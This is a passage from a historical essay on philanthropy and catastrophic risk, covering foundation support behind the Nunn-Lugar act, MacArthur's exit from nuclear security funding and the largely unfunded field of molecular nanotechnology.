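Soviet officials and scholars were making a similar case in Washington. Four of them, including Gorbachev's adviser Aleksandr Yakovlev and the deputy minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, came to ask for help between late October and 15 November. Mikhailov told a group of senators that his country had neither the facilities nor the money to store and dismantle its weapons safely.

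On 19 November, Hamburg brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana who had offered to help. Carter summarised the Harvard study. The two senators' aides had been working on something similar, and Carter stayed after the meeting with three of them to begin drafting a bill.

Nunn and Lugar invited 16 senators from both parties to breakfast two days later, on 21 November. Carter recalled at a Pentagon ceremony in 2016 that his assistant, Laura Holgate, had flown down with his material the night before. He gave the briefing again, and the group agreed to propose $500 million for destroying weapons and $200 million for humanitarian aid. The next day Nunn and Lugar made their case in the *Washington Post*.

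The Senate approved the $500 million for dismantling Soviet weapons on 25 November by 86 votes to 8. Carter and Perry later gave the date as 28 November, but that was Thanksgiving Day. The House agreed by a voice vote, and President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist. Congressional Quarterly called the episode "a remarkable last-minute turnaround", as quoted by NTI (2012), an organisation Nunn later co-founded. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen the Senate change its mind so abruptly.

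The new version, officially titled the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, was narrower than Nunn's earlier amendment and easier to describe as defence. Nunn and Lugar explain in *Nunn-Lugar Initiative* that the Pentagon could pay for the work by transferring money from its existing accounts.

After the vote, in March 1992, Carnegie also paid for Nunn, Lugar and two other senators to visit Russia and Ukraine with Hamburg, Carter and Perry. When they returned, the senators briefed President Bush and won his support for more money. Congress then added several parts of the failed amendment, including the housing for missile officers. Under President Clinton, Perry became secretary of defence, and Carter ran the programme as an assistant secretary.

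### What the programme dismantled

By December 2009, according to Lugar, the programme had eliminated:

- 7,514 nuclear warheads
- 768 intercontinental ballistic missiles and 498 sites for them
- 651 submarine-launched missiles and 32 nuclear submarines
- 155 bombers
- 960 metric tons of chemical weapons

Gloria Duffy, who coordinated the programme at the Pentagon in its early years, gave higher figures to the Commonwealth Club after the 25th anniversary. She counted 2,650 missiles and bombers and more than 11,000 warheads, but her warhead figure includes warheads that the programme only helped to eliminate. American spending had passed $15 billion by then.

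One of the emptied sites was Pervomaysk, a base in Ukraine whose missiles carried hundreds of hydrogen bombs. *The Origins of Nunn-Lugar and Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Bernstein and Wood, 2010) describes how the programme destroyed both the missiles and their silos. In 1994 an American team removed 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, enough for 20 to 30 bombs, according to Carnegie Corporation's *Backgrounder*. Within four years of the act, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had agreed to give up nuclear weapons.

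But progress was slow in the early years, because American agencies coordinated poorly and negotiating access to the sites took time. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* complained that the programme had done relatively little and turned into a Pentagon bureaucracy. Ukraine's disarmament has also looked less simple since Russia invaded in 2022. Clinton said in 2023 that he felt terrible about having persuaded the country to give up its weapons. But many of the missiles in Ukraine were nearing the end of their service lives, the government could not afford to maintain the arsenal, and most Ukrainian politicians wanted to be rid of it.

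Some of the weapons on Lugar's list would have been scrapped without American help, though later or less safely, which matters when adding up the benefits. Kennette Benedict, who directed MacArthur's peace programme until 2005, went much further than Lugar and linked the work of the foundation's grantees to a fall from 68,000 warheads to about 12,700. Those are world totals, so the fall includes thousands of American weapons that the United States dismantled itself.

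### Would Congress have acted anyway?

The timing appears to support crediting the foundations. Congress rejected help for the Soviet Union in mid-November and approved it less than two weeks later. Between the two decisions, senators heard a briefing on a foundation-funded study. Nunn told a White House forum in 1995 that the study "had an astounding effect". The Lugar Center's *Lugar Attends Pentagon Ceremony to Mark 25th Nunn-Lugar Anniversary* also credits Carter's presentation with convincing the lawmakers.

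But in the same fortnight Nunn had also gained a respected Republican partner, and the proposal had lost most of the items that sounded like foreign aid. Some of the senators who promised support at the breakfast had other reasons for doing so. Carter and Perry later wrote that Nunn had sworn Carter to secrecy about the political bargaining Carter saw there.

The length of the interval is also somewhat uncertain. Nunn remembered withdrawing the first amendment in late September and hearing Carter's report in early November, which would have left more than a month for opinion to shift for unrelated reasons. Bernstein and Wood put the withdrawal only six days before the meeting of 19 November, and their chronology fits the other accounts better than Nunn's recollection four years later.

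Nunn could learn about the danger without a foundation's help. He had been to Moscow, had expert staff of his own, and had proposed legislation before he heard the briefing. Carter and Perry acknowledge that he and Lugar had worried about loose nuclear weapons long before the Soviet Union broke up. But the senators' concern was not wholly independent of philanthropy. For years both had attended Carnegie's meetings, where they got to know Carter and Perry, and both sat with Hamburg on a small committee about the spread of nuclear weapons. It is impossible to say how much of their concern came from those meetings.

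The Soviet visitors may have mattered as much as the Americans. The political scientist Sara Kutchesfahani, whose dissertation is one of Soskis's main sources, interviewed an American arms control expert who thought none of it would have happened without Russian involvement. Lugar suggested in 1999 that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the act. Kutchesfahani also credits the visitors with turning a debate about humanitarian aid into one about American security, but Soskis found that unconvincing because American researchers were already making the same argument. One of the visitors, Andrei Kokoshin, had chaired a joint committee of American and Soviet scholars that grew out of the Pugwash conference Hamburg helped organise.

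Soskis concludes that philanthropy's main contribution was speed. Nunn might well have passed a similar law without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as fast. Congress was about to adjourn for the year, and he had to persuade hostile colleagues. Within days, the study gave him a detailed analysis and an expert who could answer their questions. Soskis thinks that because the Soviet Union was about to collapse, the time saved could have determined whether some nuclear material was secure.

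This seems right about the vote but less certain about the weapons, since nobody has shown that a particular bomb would have gone missing if the law had passed later. A bill that failed in November could have come back early in 1992, when four new countries had nuclear weapons on their soil and the danger needed less explaining. The foundations might then have saved only a few months, and the Pentagon was slow to use its new authority. The early date certainly let American senators arrive in Moscow and Kyiv in March with a programme already in law, while the new governments were deciding what to do with their arsenals.

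The evidence also comes mostly from people with a stake in the story. Soskis relied on participants' memoirs and foundations' own publications, and Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* lists his report as a review of existing literature, separately from its full case studies. He left two important questions open: how much of the Harvard study ended up in the bill, and whether the researchers could have done some version of the work with university money. A case study he quotes, from a casebook by Joel Fleishman, calls a straight line from the grants to the act "a gross oversimplification". The foundations could still have made a real difference, and they very probably did make one to the timing.

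### Early for a danger they had not foreseen

Carnegie and MacArthur were late in responding to the arms race. Their large programmes began almost forty years after Hiroshima, when presidents had long treated nuclear war as a serious danger and the biggest protests were already over. For the loose weapons of 1991, however, the funding was in effect early. The experts had salaries, access to senators and Soviet contacts before anyone had written a detailed warning about the arsenal of a disintegrating superpower.

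The foundations had not predicted the breakup of the Soviet Union. Carnegie's *Backgrounder* puts its 1983 programme under a heading about preparing for the breakup, but the 1983 report contains no such idea. Hamburg described the Soviet Union as a hostile, heavily armed state that the United States would have to live with, and hoped that relations might improve over the coming decades. In 1988 he told Gorbachev that the Cold War could be over by the turn of the century, and as they left, Nunn said Hamburg might have been a little optimistic about the date.

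They were partly lucky, but Hamburg's way of giving money had made such luck more likely. Carnegie had paid for people who understood the weapons, and had spent eight years introducing them to politicians who might need their help. A grant for one treaty would have been useless once the Soviet Union was falling apart. A former member of Carter's staff told Kutchesfahani that without those relationships, the research and the legislation might never have come together.

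This kind of readiness is expensive. The Harvard study was only a small part of the cost, because it depended on a field that had taken many years to build. In Adams's seven years, MacArthur alone gave $133 million to 655 recipients, most of whom had nothing to do with Nunn-Lugar. Soskis could not find a total for the two foundations. Even a few hundred million dollars would be small compared with $15 billion in federal spending, but a donor in 1984 could not have known that such an opportunity would come.

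Carter's team could adapt within months partly because the new problem involved the same warheads and many of the same officials that arms control specialists had been studying since the 1970s. Experts on Soviet missiles would have been much less useful against an engineered virus. The field's readiness also had to be maintained, and most of the large foundations lost interest in nuclear weapons during the 1990s, while the Pentagon was still dismantling the missiles.

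## MacArthur's exit from nuclear security, 2020 to 2026

The number of foundations funding work on international security began to fall before the Cold War ended. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count by Mitchel Wallerstein, a vice-president of the MacArthur Foundation, of 75 foundations in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. MacArthur and Carnegie were expanding their programmes for part of that time, so the field was coming to depend on a few large donors.

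After 1991 many foundations shifted their attention to civil wars and terrorism. Some thought arms control had stalled, and others doubted that their grants had mattered much. Wallerstein wrote that many analysts thought private support "probably did not have a major impact" on the end of the Cold War. The Ford Foundation, which had paid for the first university centres, left the field in the 2000s, as did the W. Alton Jones Foundation. Research groups asked governments for money instead, but government funding shrank too.

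The MacArthur Foundation gave $460 million to nuclear security over three decades and then another $100 million between 2015 and 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. In February 2021 it told its grantees that it was leaving the field. A year later Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons, and MacArthur's critics felt it had left too early.

### A deadline for ending bomb material

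Julia Stasch took over at MacArthur in 2014, when the foundation had 18 programmes, and closed most of them to make room for a few time-limited Big Bets. The board approved one on nuclear weapons in December 2015. It aimed to end the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium and to eliminate existing stocks. Every nuclear weapon needs at least one of these materials. Governments had scrapped most of their Cold War weapons but had not cut their stocks of the materials as deeply, and what remained could be used to make tens of thousands more weapons.

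MacArthur would pay experts to develop proposals, keep rival countries talking and train new specialists. It expected that by 2025 this work would help stabilise the "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, institutions and habits that restrain nuclear weapons. Governments would then negotiate a worldwide agreement on the material by 2030.

In 2015 this was ambitious but not absurd. President Obama had called for a world without nuclear weapons, and a series of summits that began in 2010 was persuading countries to reduce or give up their stocks of weapons-usable nuclear material. Donald Trump won the 2016 election, and in 2017 MacArthur's board put more money into protecting existing agreements but hardly changed the programme's methods or the results it expected. Grantees were now mostly trying to slow a deterioration, while the foundation still planned to judge them by their progress towards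 a global agreement. By mid-2020 the United States had abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran and a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles.

Between October 2014 and June 2020, MacArthur made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations. It was the largest private funder of nuclear work for most of that time.

### What the evaluation measured

MacArthur had hired an outside firm, ORS Impact, to follow the programme from 2017. Its staff interviewed grantees, officials and other experts, surveyed grantees and funders, and tracked stocks of nuclear material. They also had specialists analyse what members of Congress said and did about nuclear weapons. The resulting report, *Nuclear Challenges* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), called a gain "palliative" if it slowed a decline, "stabilizing" if it kept conditions steady and "transformative" if it improved them.

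Most of the gains eased the problem without solving it. Grantees had given officials many workable proposals and had kept experts and diplomats from hostile countries in contact. A few members of Congress took an interest, largely along party lines. The evaluators could connect grantees to decisions in a few cases, such as the closure of a plutonium plant in South Carolina and American funding for research on whether naval submarines could run on low-enriched uranium. But a treaty to end production of weapons-usable material had stalled at the United Nations, and a proposed moratorium on highly enriched uranium in Latin America had not reached formal negotiations either.

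The evaluators saw no clear "line of sight" to a stable regime by 2025 unless politics improved and MacArthur changed its plan. They found no evidence of any path to the 2030 agreement.

That is good evidence that MacArthur would miss its target, but much weaker evidence about whether the grants were worth making, because the evaluators could not isolate the grants' effect. For example, the numbers of nuclear-armed countries and warheads had not risen, but the evaluators could find no link between either fact and the foundation's money. They thought slow progress might be due to hostile politics, inadequate data or flaws in the plan, and did not choose among these explanations.

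MacArthur nevertheless decided to abandon both its target and the field of nuclear security. Three staff members, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, explained that the foundation could not see how to reach its goals in the time allowed. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* called it puzzling that the board had not adjusted the goals instead. The association had reason to object, since MacArthur supplied $400,000 of its $1.6 million budget, but the question is fair. The foundation had itself assumed in its timetable that stabilising the regime would take the whole term of a sympathetic president elected in 2020. Joe Biden, who was much friendlier to arms control than Trump, won that election, and MacArthur announced its exit a month after his inauguration.

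Krepon noted that the foundation's assets had grown with the stock market, and blamed changing fashions in grantmaking for its exit. John Palfrey, who had succeeded Stasch as president in 2019, said in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* that a foundation cannot change with the times or take on different grantees if it never ends programmes. That would justify closing any programme eventually, but it does not explain why MacArthur closed this one earlier than planned.

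### Why prevention is hard to evaluate

Krepon thought MacArthur had used the wrong test. He argued that in this field, what does not happen matters as much as what does, and that every year without a nuclear explosion is a success that took considerable effort. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association added that people had been trying to end the production of bomb material since the 1960s, so it was unrealistic to expect a breakthrough in five or ten years.

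Six years without a nuclear war are very weak evidence that a grant programme reduced the risk. Ruhl (2023) combined published estimates in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* and put the chance of nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year. If a six-year programme cut this to 0.5 per cent, which would be an astonishing achievement, the chance of six years without a nuclear war would be 0.995 to the power of 6, or about 97 per cent. If the programme had no effect, the chance would be 0.99 to the power of 6, or about 94 per cent. Even eighty years without a nuclear war would favour the conclusion that the risk had been halved, over the conclusion that it had not changed, by only about three to two.

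The 1 per cent figure is very uncertain, and Ruhl cites a range from 0.1 to 10 per cent a year. Specialists also disagree about which policies reduce the danger, including whether a country should promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They usually cannot test their theories, because nobody can rerun a crisis without the treaty or back channel that may have calmed it.

Evaluators therefore look at earlier steps, such as whether an official read a proposal or a senator changed position. These are easier to observe but still hard to credit to a grant. Toma (2022) points out in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* that few politicians will admit a lobbying campaign changed their vote. Much of the evidence is only correlation.

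Under Krepon's test, every year without a nuclear war counts as a success, so no grant can fail until a war begins, and a foundation could waste money for decades without finding out. MacArthur's test had the opposite fault. Its target required governments all over the world to agree, so the foundation was almost bound to miss it.

Neither test would have worked well on Carnegie's grants of the 1980s, whose value became obvious only when the Soviet Union collapsed. In the meantime, a funder can check smaller things, such as whether the experts it supports do good work and whether officials listen to them. By those standards MacArthur's grantees did fairly well, though much of the evidence came from the grantees themselves.

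### The last $30 million

MacArthur left gradually. It set aside about $30 million for a final three-year round of grants, which it called the Capstone. This gave grantees time to look for other donors, and several praised how the foundation handled its departure.

By February 2022 the foundation had awarded $21.3 million of this money to 28 organisations, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Chang and her colleagues had planned to commit the rest by the middle of the year. Russia, a nuclear power, began its full invasion of Ukraine on 24 February. The invasion did not change MacArthur's decision to leave, and the foundation gave out its last nuclear grants while Russia was making threats in the largest European war since 1945.

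The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) rated four groups of grants on a scale from "no progress" through "some" and "mixed" to "good".

| Purpose | Amount | Grantees | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some |
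| Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some |
| Support established organisations | $12.8 million | 10 | Good |

About $4 million more went to other grants. The ratings were based mainly on 62 interviews, about half of them with grantees. They describe the health of the field and do not show whether nuclear war became less likely.

Even the "good" rating needs some qualification. Nearly half of the ten established organisations had found some replacement money, but most of the ten doubted they could carry on as before. The deterrence researchers had only two years, too little time to produce much scholarship. Some grantees also noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because funding was scarce and working conditions were poor. MacArthur had used part of the Capstone to bring such people in, and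 its departure made it harder for them to stay.

The evaluation acknowledged that the foundation had left "at a sensitive moment". Staff members also concluded that other funders should make a concrete plan for ending a programme when they start it.

### How large the gap was

Toma, who had led an association of peace and security funders, wrote the most detailed estimate of the damage in June 2022, with some funding from the Patient Philanthropy Fund. Private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear work between 2014 and 2020, and MacArthur gave about $15 million of that, just under a third.

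The expected gap was smaller than $15 million because Longview Philanthropy, a new donor that advises wealthy people on their giving, hoped to provide about $10 million a year. MacArthur's final grants would also continue at about $10 million a year until 2023. Toma therefore expected little change in total funding at first, then a shortfall of around $5 million a year that would leave the field with $42 million.

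This estimate assumed that Longview's hopes would be met and that no other funder would leave. It also treated all dollars as equally useful, but Toma explained that MacArthur's grants had been large and flexible and had lasted several years, and that some recipients had few other major funders. By July 2023 Ruhl was describing a large shortfall, caused partly by the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

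Estimates of the field's size vary too. Coefficient Giving's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* gives an older figure of about $30 million a year from several major American foundations. If that had been the whole field, MacArthur's share would have been about half, but the figure leaves out some important funding. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, for instance, has a budget of $17 million to $18 million, mostly from sources other than foundations.

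Toma was very confident that the exit would cause a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The 2024 evaluation found a milder picture among established organisations: a couple thought that they or the field were in crisis, a couple were confident, and most were anxious but hopeful. Fundraising appeals are a poor measure of the damage. In July 2021 Tierney, the head of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote to supporters "with considerable urgency" about the loss of MacArthur's funding (Tierney 2021, *‘A big blow’*), but in 2024 he told Inside Philanthropy that the centre was "very stable".

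Toma puts American government spending at $63.4 billion a year, roughly 1,500 times what private donors would have left. A missing $5 million could still matter, because the government pays few people to ask whether the country needs its nuclear weapons. Most of its money goes to the weapons and the systems that carry them, and experts who depend on the government have reasons to be careful about asking. Independent experts need somebody else to pay them, and a small sum can support a large share of them. The Arms Control Association, one of the field's best-known groups, had the equivalent of eleven and a half full-time employees.

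### Nuclear philanthropy in 2026

Carnegie is now the largest private funder in the field. In April 2025 it announced a joint fund, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, with Longview, the charity Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The members offered up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Applicants send one proposal to Carnegie, which shares it with the other members. Each member independently chooses what to support and may get matching money for it.

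The fund would provide at most about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. Some of that money comes from Carnegie and Longview, which were already funding the field, so the net gain is probably smaller.

The first round drew nearly 500 applications. On 29 January 2026 the members awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects. MIT received $600,000 to study whether inspectors could verify that a satellite carries no nuclear weapon, and a British verification group received $473,500 to estimate the size of China's programme from public sources. Carnegie also announced $8.2 million of its own grants that day, including $500,000 for the American branch of Pugwash. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) includes nearly $3 million for consortium projects in that total, so the combined funding was about $10.7 million.

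According to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the first round attracted over $68 million in promising proposals, and the consortium funded about 8 per cent of them by value. Longview has an interest in calling proposals promising because it is trying to raise money. But even if only a quarter of them deserved the description, the good ones would have needed about three times what the consortium awarded. Nuclear security therefore has the capacity to absorb more funding, which work on other global catastrophic risks lacked in 2014, but it is short of donors.

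Some people hoped that MacArthur's departure would force the field to change. Toma had seen donors keep weak organisations on "philanthropic life-support" for years and thought some should merge or close. Persbo and Seyle, who work for PAX sapiens, blamed arms control groups for failing to adapt as money grew scarce. In *Why nuclear arms control is dead*, published in The Hill, Ward Wilson, who runs a group opposed to nuclear weapons, took the exits of MacArthur and seven earlier funders as a sign that they had lost faith in gradual arms control. He called for a direct attack on the belief that nuclear weapons keep countries safe.

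Wilson was guessing at the funders' motives. One of the seven, the Skoll Foundation, said in 2024 that it had no plans to change its work against nuclear proliferation. The renewal has also been modest so far. Many of the consortium's 12 projects deal with newer problems, such as weapons in space, but most of the money went to universities and established research organisations. None of the projects is a campaign for nuclear abolition.

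Other large foundations have not filled MacArthur's place. The Hewlett Foundation (2026), which once had a nuclear security programme, announced $100 million over five years to address the dangers of artificial intelligence, biotechnology and quantum computing. In May the Rockefeller Foundation (2026) helped launch a Global Coalition for Nuclear Philanthropy, but its purpose is to promote nuclear energy. Palfrey said in 2024 that he was confident MacArthur would support peace and security again in some form, with a different strategy.

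New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026, a week after the consortium's first awards. The two governments were not negotiating a successor. Nobody has shown that MacArthur's money would have saved the treaty. Longview now pays for detailed proposals that officials could use if talks resume, much as Carnegie and MacArthur had experts ready in 1991.

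## Molecular nanotechnology, a warning that drew little money

The donors who funded Pugwash, arms control research and the nuclear freeze worried about weapons that already existed. In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler warned about machines that nobody had built then or has built since. Private donors gave the subject very little money, which has done no visible harm so far.

### What Drexler described

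In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines small enough to bond atoms together a few at a time and build almost anything the laws of nature allow. A more technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), dealt with the physics of tiny factories. A mature system would sit on a desktop and use arrays of minute devices to assemble simple molecules according to a data file. Drexler calls this atomically precise manufacturing. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) lists Drexler's estimates, including that such a system could make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, and could double its own production capacity in the same time.

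Much of the danger comes from that doubling. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix, who co-founded the small non-profit Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, gave the example of a factory that copied itself in a day and could yield a billion factories in a month. Thirty doublings multiply the starting number by about 1.07 billion.

In the best-known scenario, "grey goo", tiny self-copying machines outcompete living things and consume the planet's resources. Drexler has since said this could not happen by accident, because someone would have to design such machines deliberately. Phoenix expected someone to try eventually, but worried more about weapons. A country with a long enough lead could mass-produce new weapons, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that.

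### Who paid

Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986. According to the institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, they wanted to secure the benefits of such technologies while avoiding misuse and accidents. A later fundraising appeal, *Foresight Challenge Grant for 2004*, announced that the institute's next stage was to make molecular nanotechnology happen "sooner rather than later". A gift to Foresight therefore supported both warnings about the technology and efforts to bring it about.

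No programme like Ford's or Carnegie's on arms control followed. In *California Dreamin’*, the historian Patrick McCray (2012) studied Californian technological visionaries of this period, including Drexler's circle. He found that they worked mostly outside the normal system of scientific patronage and relied on whatever support they could get from entrepreneurs, venture capitalists, private foundations and curious citizens.

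The sums were small. Foresight built its 2003 and 2004 appeals around challenge grants of $50,000 and $40,000. In 2013 its revenue was $814,135, while the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a sister organisation, took in $2,194. Phoenix estimated total spending on atomically precise manufacturing in 2014 at around $1 million a year, excluding any secret government project. At that rate, forty years of work would have cost $40 million, less than half of what MacArthur spent on nuclear security between 2014 and 2020.

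### Public money for a different nanotechnology

In 2000 the US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies. It spent about $20.9 billion from 2001 to 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). The initiative's *NNI Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* puts the cumulative total at nearly $47 billion, including the request for 2026.

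Almost none of this funding went to Drexler's project. The official definition of nanotechnology, which the National Academies' *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) quotes, covers research at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Many chemists and materials scientists already worked at that scale, so they could qualify for funding without any interest in assemblers. Early products included sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers.

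Some members of Congress thought they were funding something more ambitious. The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, quoted one who looked forward to "an age of self-replication" during a debate in November 2003. The resulting law had a research budget of $3.7 billion, according to Risk Management's *Nanotech's Troubled Past* (2013). An earlier version of the bill had also called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and, if so, for a timeline and a research agenda. Late in the process, Congress changed the study's subject to "molecular self-assembly", which scientists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, admitted that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed.

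Relations between Drexler's followers and established scientists had once been better. About 300 people registered for Foresight's conference in November 1998, more than 120 of them from universities or government laboratories, and the National Science Foundation sponsored a forum there. But MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes a lunchtime speech in which Drexler cited a mentor's view that rudeness promotes scientific progress, then harshly attacked his critics. He also called it a "national disgrace" that health policy ignored cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them.

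Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had attended two earlier Foresight conferences and credited Drexler's books with a "tremendous effect on the field". In an exchange published in December 2003, he insisted that assemblers were impossible and accused Drexler of having "scared our children".

Phoenix thought money was behind much of the hostility. Leaders of mainstream nanotechnology feared that talk of catastrophe would lead politicians to cut funding for the whole field. From the mid-1990s, scientists who worked on Drexler's ideas found that doing so limited their careers. An article in Nanotechnology Now similarly accused Smalley of denying that assemblers were possible in order to protect funding. These accusations come from advocates, and a chemist who sincerely thought assemblers impossible would also have opposed spending on them. The public quarrel with Smalley began in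 2001, so it cannot explain why the initiative started without Drexler. Drexler had joked at the 1998 conference that he had never applied for a government grant.

A National Academies committee eventually considered whether molecular nanotechnology was feasible, devoting four pages to the question in 2006. The committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but said that nobody could yet predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems. It recommended funding experiments. Drexler said in Beckstead's *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (2014) that this recommendation disappeared from the executive summary and got little attention. A 2007 plan for developing the technology, with sponsors including the Waitt Family Foundation, Sun Microsystems and Foresight, also had little visible effect. Drexler partly blamed vague recommendations and the absence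 of influential participants.

### Muehlhauser's eight fields

Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for Open Philanthropy, compares this history with seven others to find lessons for the young field of AI risk. He chose cases that resembled that field or had good histories available, and read or skimmed more than 50 books. Only his work on bioethics was fairly thorough. The other accounts were quick impressions, which he warned were more likely to be mistaken. For example, he spent under ten hours on the conservative legal movement and relied mainly on one book.

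| Field | Main sources of money | What shaped its growth |
|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Foundations and government, $10–20 million by the end of the 1970s | Doctors had neglected medical ethics |
| Cryonics | Mostly philanthropists | Hostility from cryobiologists, doubtful feasibility |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Mostly philanthropists | Hostility from chemists, doubtful feasibility |
| Neoliberalism | Companies and wealthy people | Decades of work on ideas that suited its donors, and luck |
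| Conservative legal movement | A few foundations, and companies | Donors accepted harsh criticism and changed strategy |
| American geriatrics | The Hartford Foundation, $451 million by 2012 | Training, research centres and new curricula |
| American environmentalism | Many small donors, with early foundation grants | A sudden rise in public concern |
| Animal advocacy | Members and small donors | Grassroots campaigns |

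Muehlhauser's main finding was that people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, and that these often work. Donors can fund workshops, fellowships, professorships and new centres to build academic research, or student clubs, local meetings and popular media to build advocacy. The eight fields he studied differed greatly in who paid, how actively donors shaped the work and how much growth came from outside events. Most eventually became large, so the sample may make these methods look more reliable than they are.

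Bioethics shows how well early donors can help a field grow. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the initial funding for the Hastings Center, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute that had 20 full-time scholars within three years. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 per cent required one by 1984. Muehlhauser suspected that the field would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, though he found this hard to establish.

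He proposed three reasons why cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had done so badly. Their advocates sought popular attention before doing much technical work, which irritated scientists who felt their own research deserved the attention more. The advocates were also dismissive of those scientists, from whom they needed recruits and research money. The scientists then worked to keep them out. According to a member of the cryonics movement, cryobiologists changed their society's bylaws to block new members and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

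The chronology of nanotechnology fits this explanation, since Drexler's popular book came out six years before his technical one. Muehlhauser misdates the federal initiative to 2003. By then it was already three years old, and many scientists depended on it. He was very uncertain whether the hostility had made much difference, and acknowledged that doubts about feasibility might fully explain the slow growth.

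His cases give some reason for that caution. Bioethicists annoyed doctors too, yet their field flourished because doctors had largely neglected medical ethics, and courts and government commissions needed advice. Chemists, by contrast, were already working at the nanoscale and had no intention of giving it up. Cryonics and nanotechnology also depended on facts about nature that organising could not change, whereas neoliberals mainly had to persuade people.

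The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines*, pointed out in a reply to The New Atlantis that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research was American. The feud was irrelevant in China, Korea and Japan, but nobody there has built a nanofactory either. Jones told Open Philanthropy that progress had been slow mainly because the science is so hard. That seems a more convincing main explanation than hostility, although the field probably lost some talented people because of it.

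### Failure or sound judgement?

Nanotechnology appears to have the longest funding lag so far, because forty years after the warning there is still no large, lasting programme. But a long lag may mean either that donors have overlooked a danger or that the danger does not yet need their money.

Open Philanthropy looked into the risk in 2015, mainly by talking to five people. Most of them found some form of the technology plausible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous version might take as little as a decade with heavy investment and an agreed plan, while the other three expected it to take longer. The staff concluded that the technology "does not yet pose a significant risk". Nick Beckstead, who prepared the review, had worked with Drexler at Oxford, so hostility to Drexler is unlikely to explain that conclusion.

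Later assessments are similar. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that few people work on the risk, but also that low investment in the technology makes the risk less urgent. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes the technology as still at an early stage.

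Donors were probably right not to pay for a large programme, but this may not have been good judgement, since there is little sign that any major foundation examined the question before Open Philanthropy did, 29 years after the warning. A careful feasibility study in the 1990s would have cost little compared with what was at stake. It might have been as inconclusive as the 2006 review, but it could have identified which experiments to watch.

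The lack of money may have kept the danger away. Drexler told Beckstead that without a change in attitudes and research priorities, nobody would develop the technology for a long time. If he was right, the scientists who shut out his supporters also delayed the weapons he feared.

### What an early funder risks

The most obvious risk is funding work on a danger that never appears. Suppose a donor spent $1 million a year for forty years on each of ten speculative dangers, and only one proved real. The donor would have spent $400 million, $360 million of it on the other nine. That could still be worthwhile if the work on the real one helped prevent a catastrophe. But, as with nuclear security, the donor might never find out which grants had been wasted.

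A backlash can harm work on other subjects. Many people who study responsible innovation see the Drexler-Smalley dispute as a warning against focusing on distant technologies, according to notes of a conversation that Open Philanthropy cites. A donor who promotes a weak case can therefore make it harder for later, well-supported warnings to get a hearing.

Money meant for safety can also speed up the technology. Drexler wanted donors to pay for meetings on the feasibility of molecular nanotechnology, which he hoped would mobilise people and resources to build it. He knew of no technical research agenda for making it safer, and thought major policy research would be premature until more experts accepted the basic idea. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, but Open Philanthropy could not tell whether faster progress was desirable. Critics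 later accused AI safety donors of speeding up the technology they feared.

Even experts who agree about a danger can change their minds about how to reduce it. Phoenix once thought a secret government project would be safer than development by hobbyists and academics, but by 2014 he thought the opposite. A donor who had followed his earlier advice would have backed the route he later considered more dangerous.

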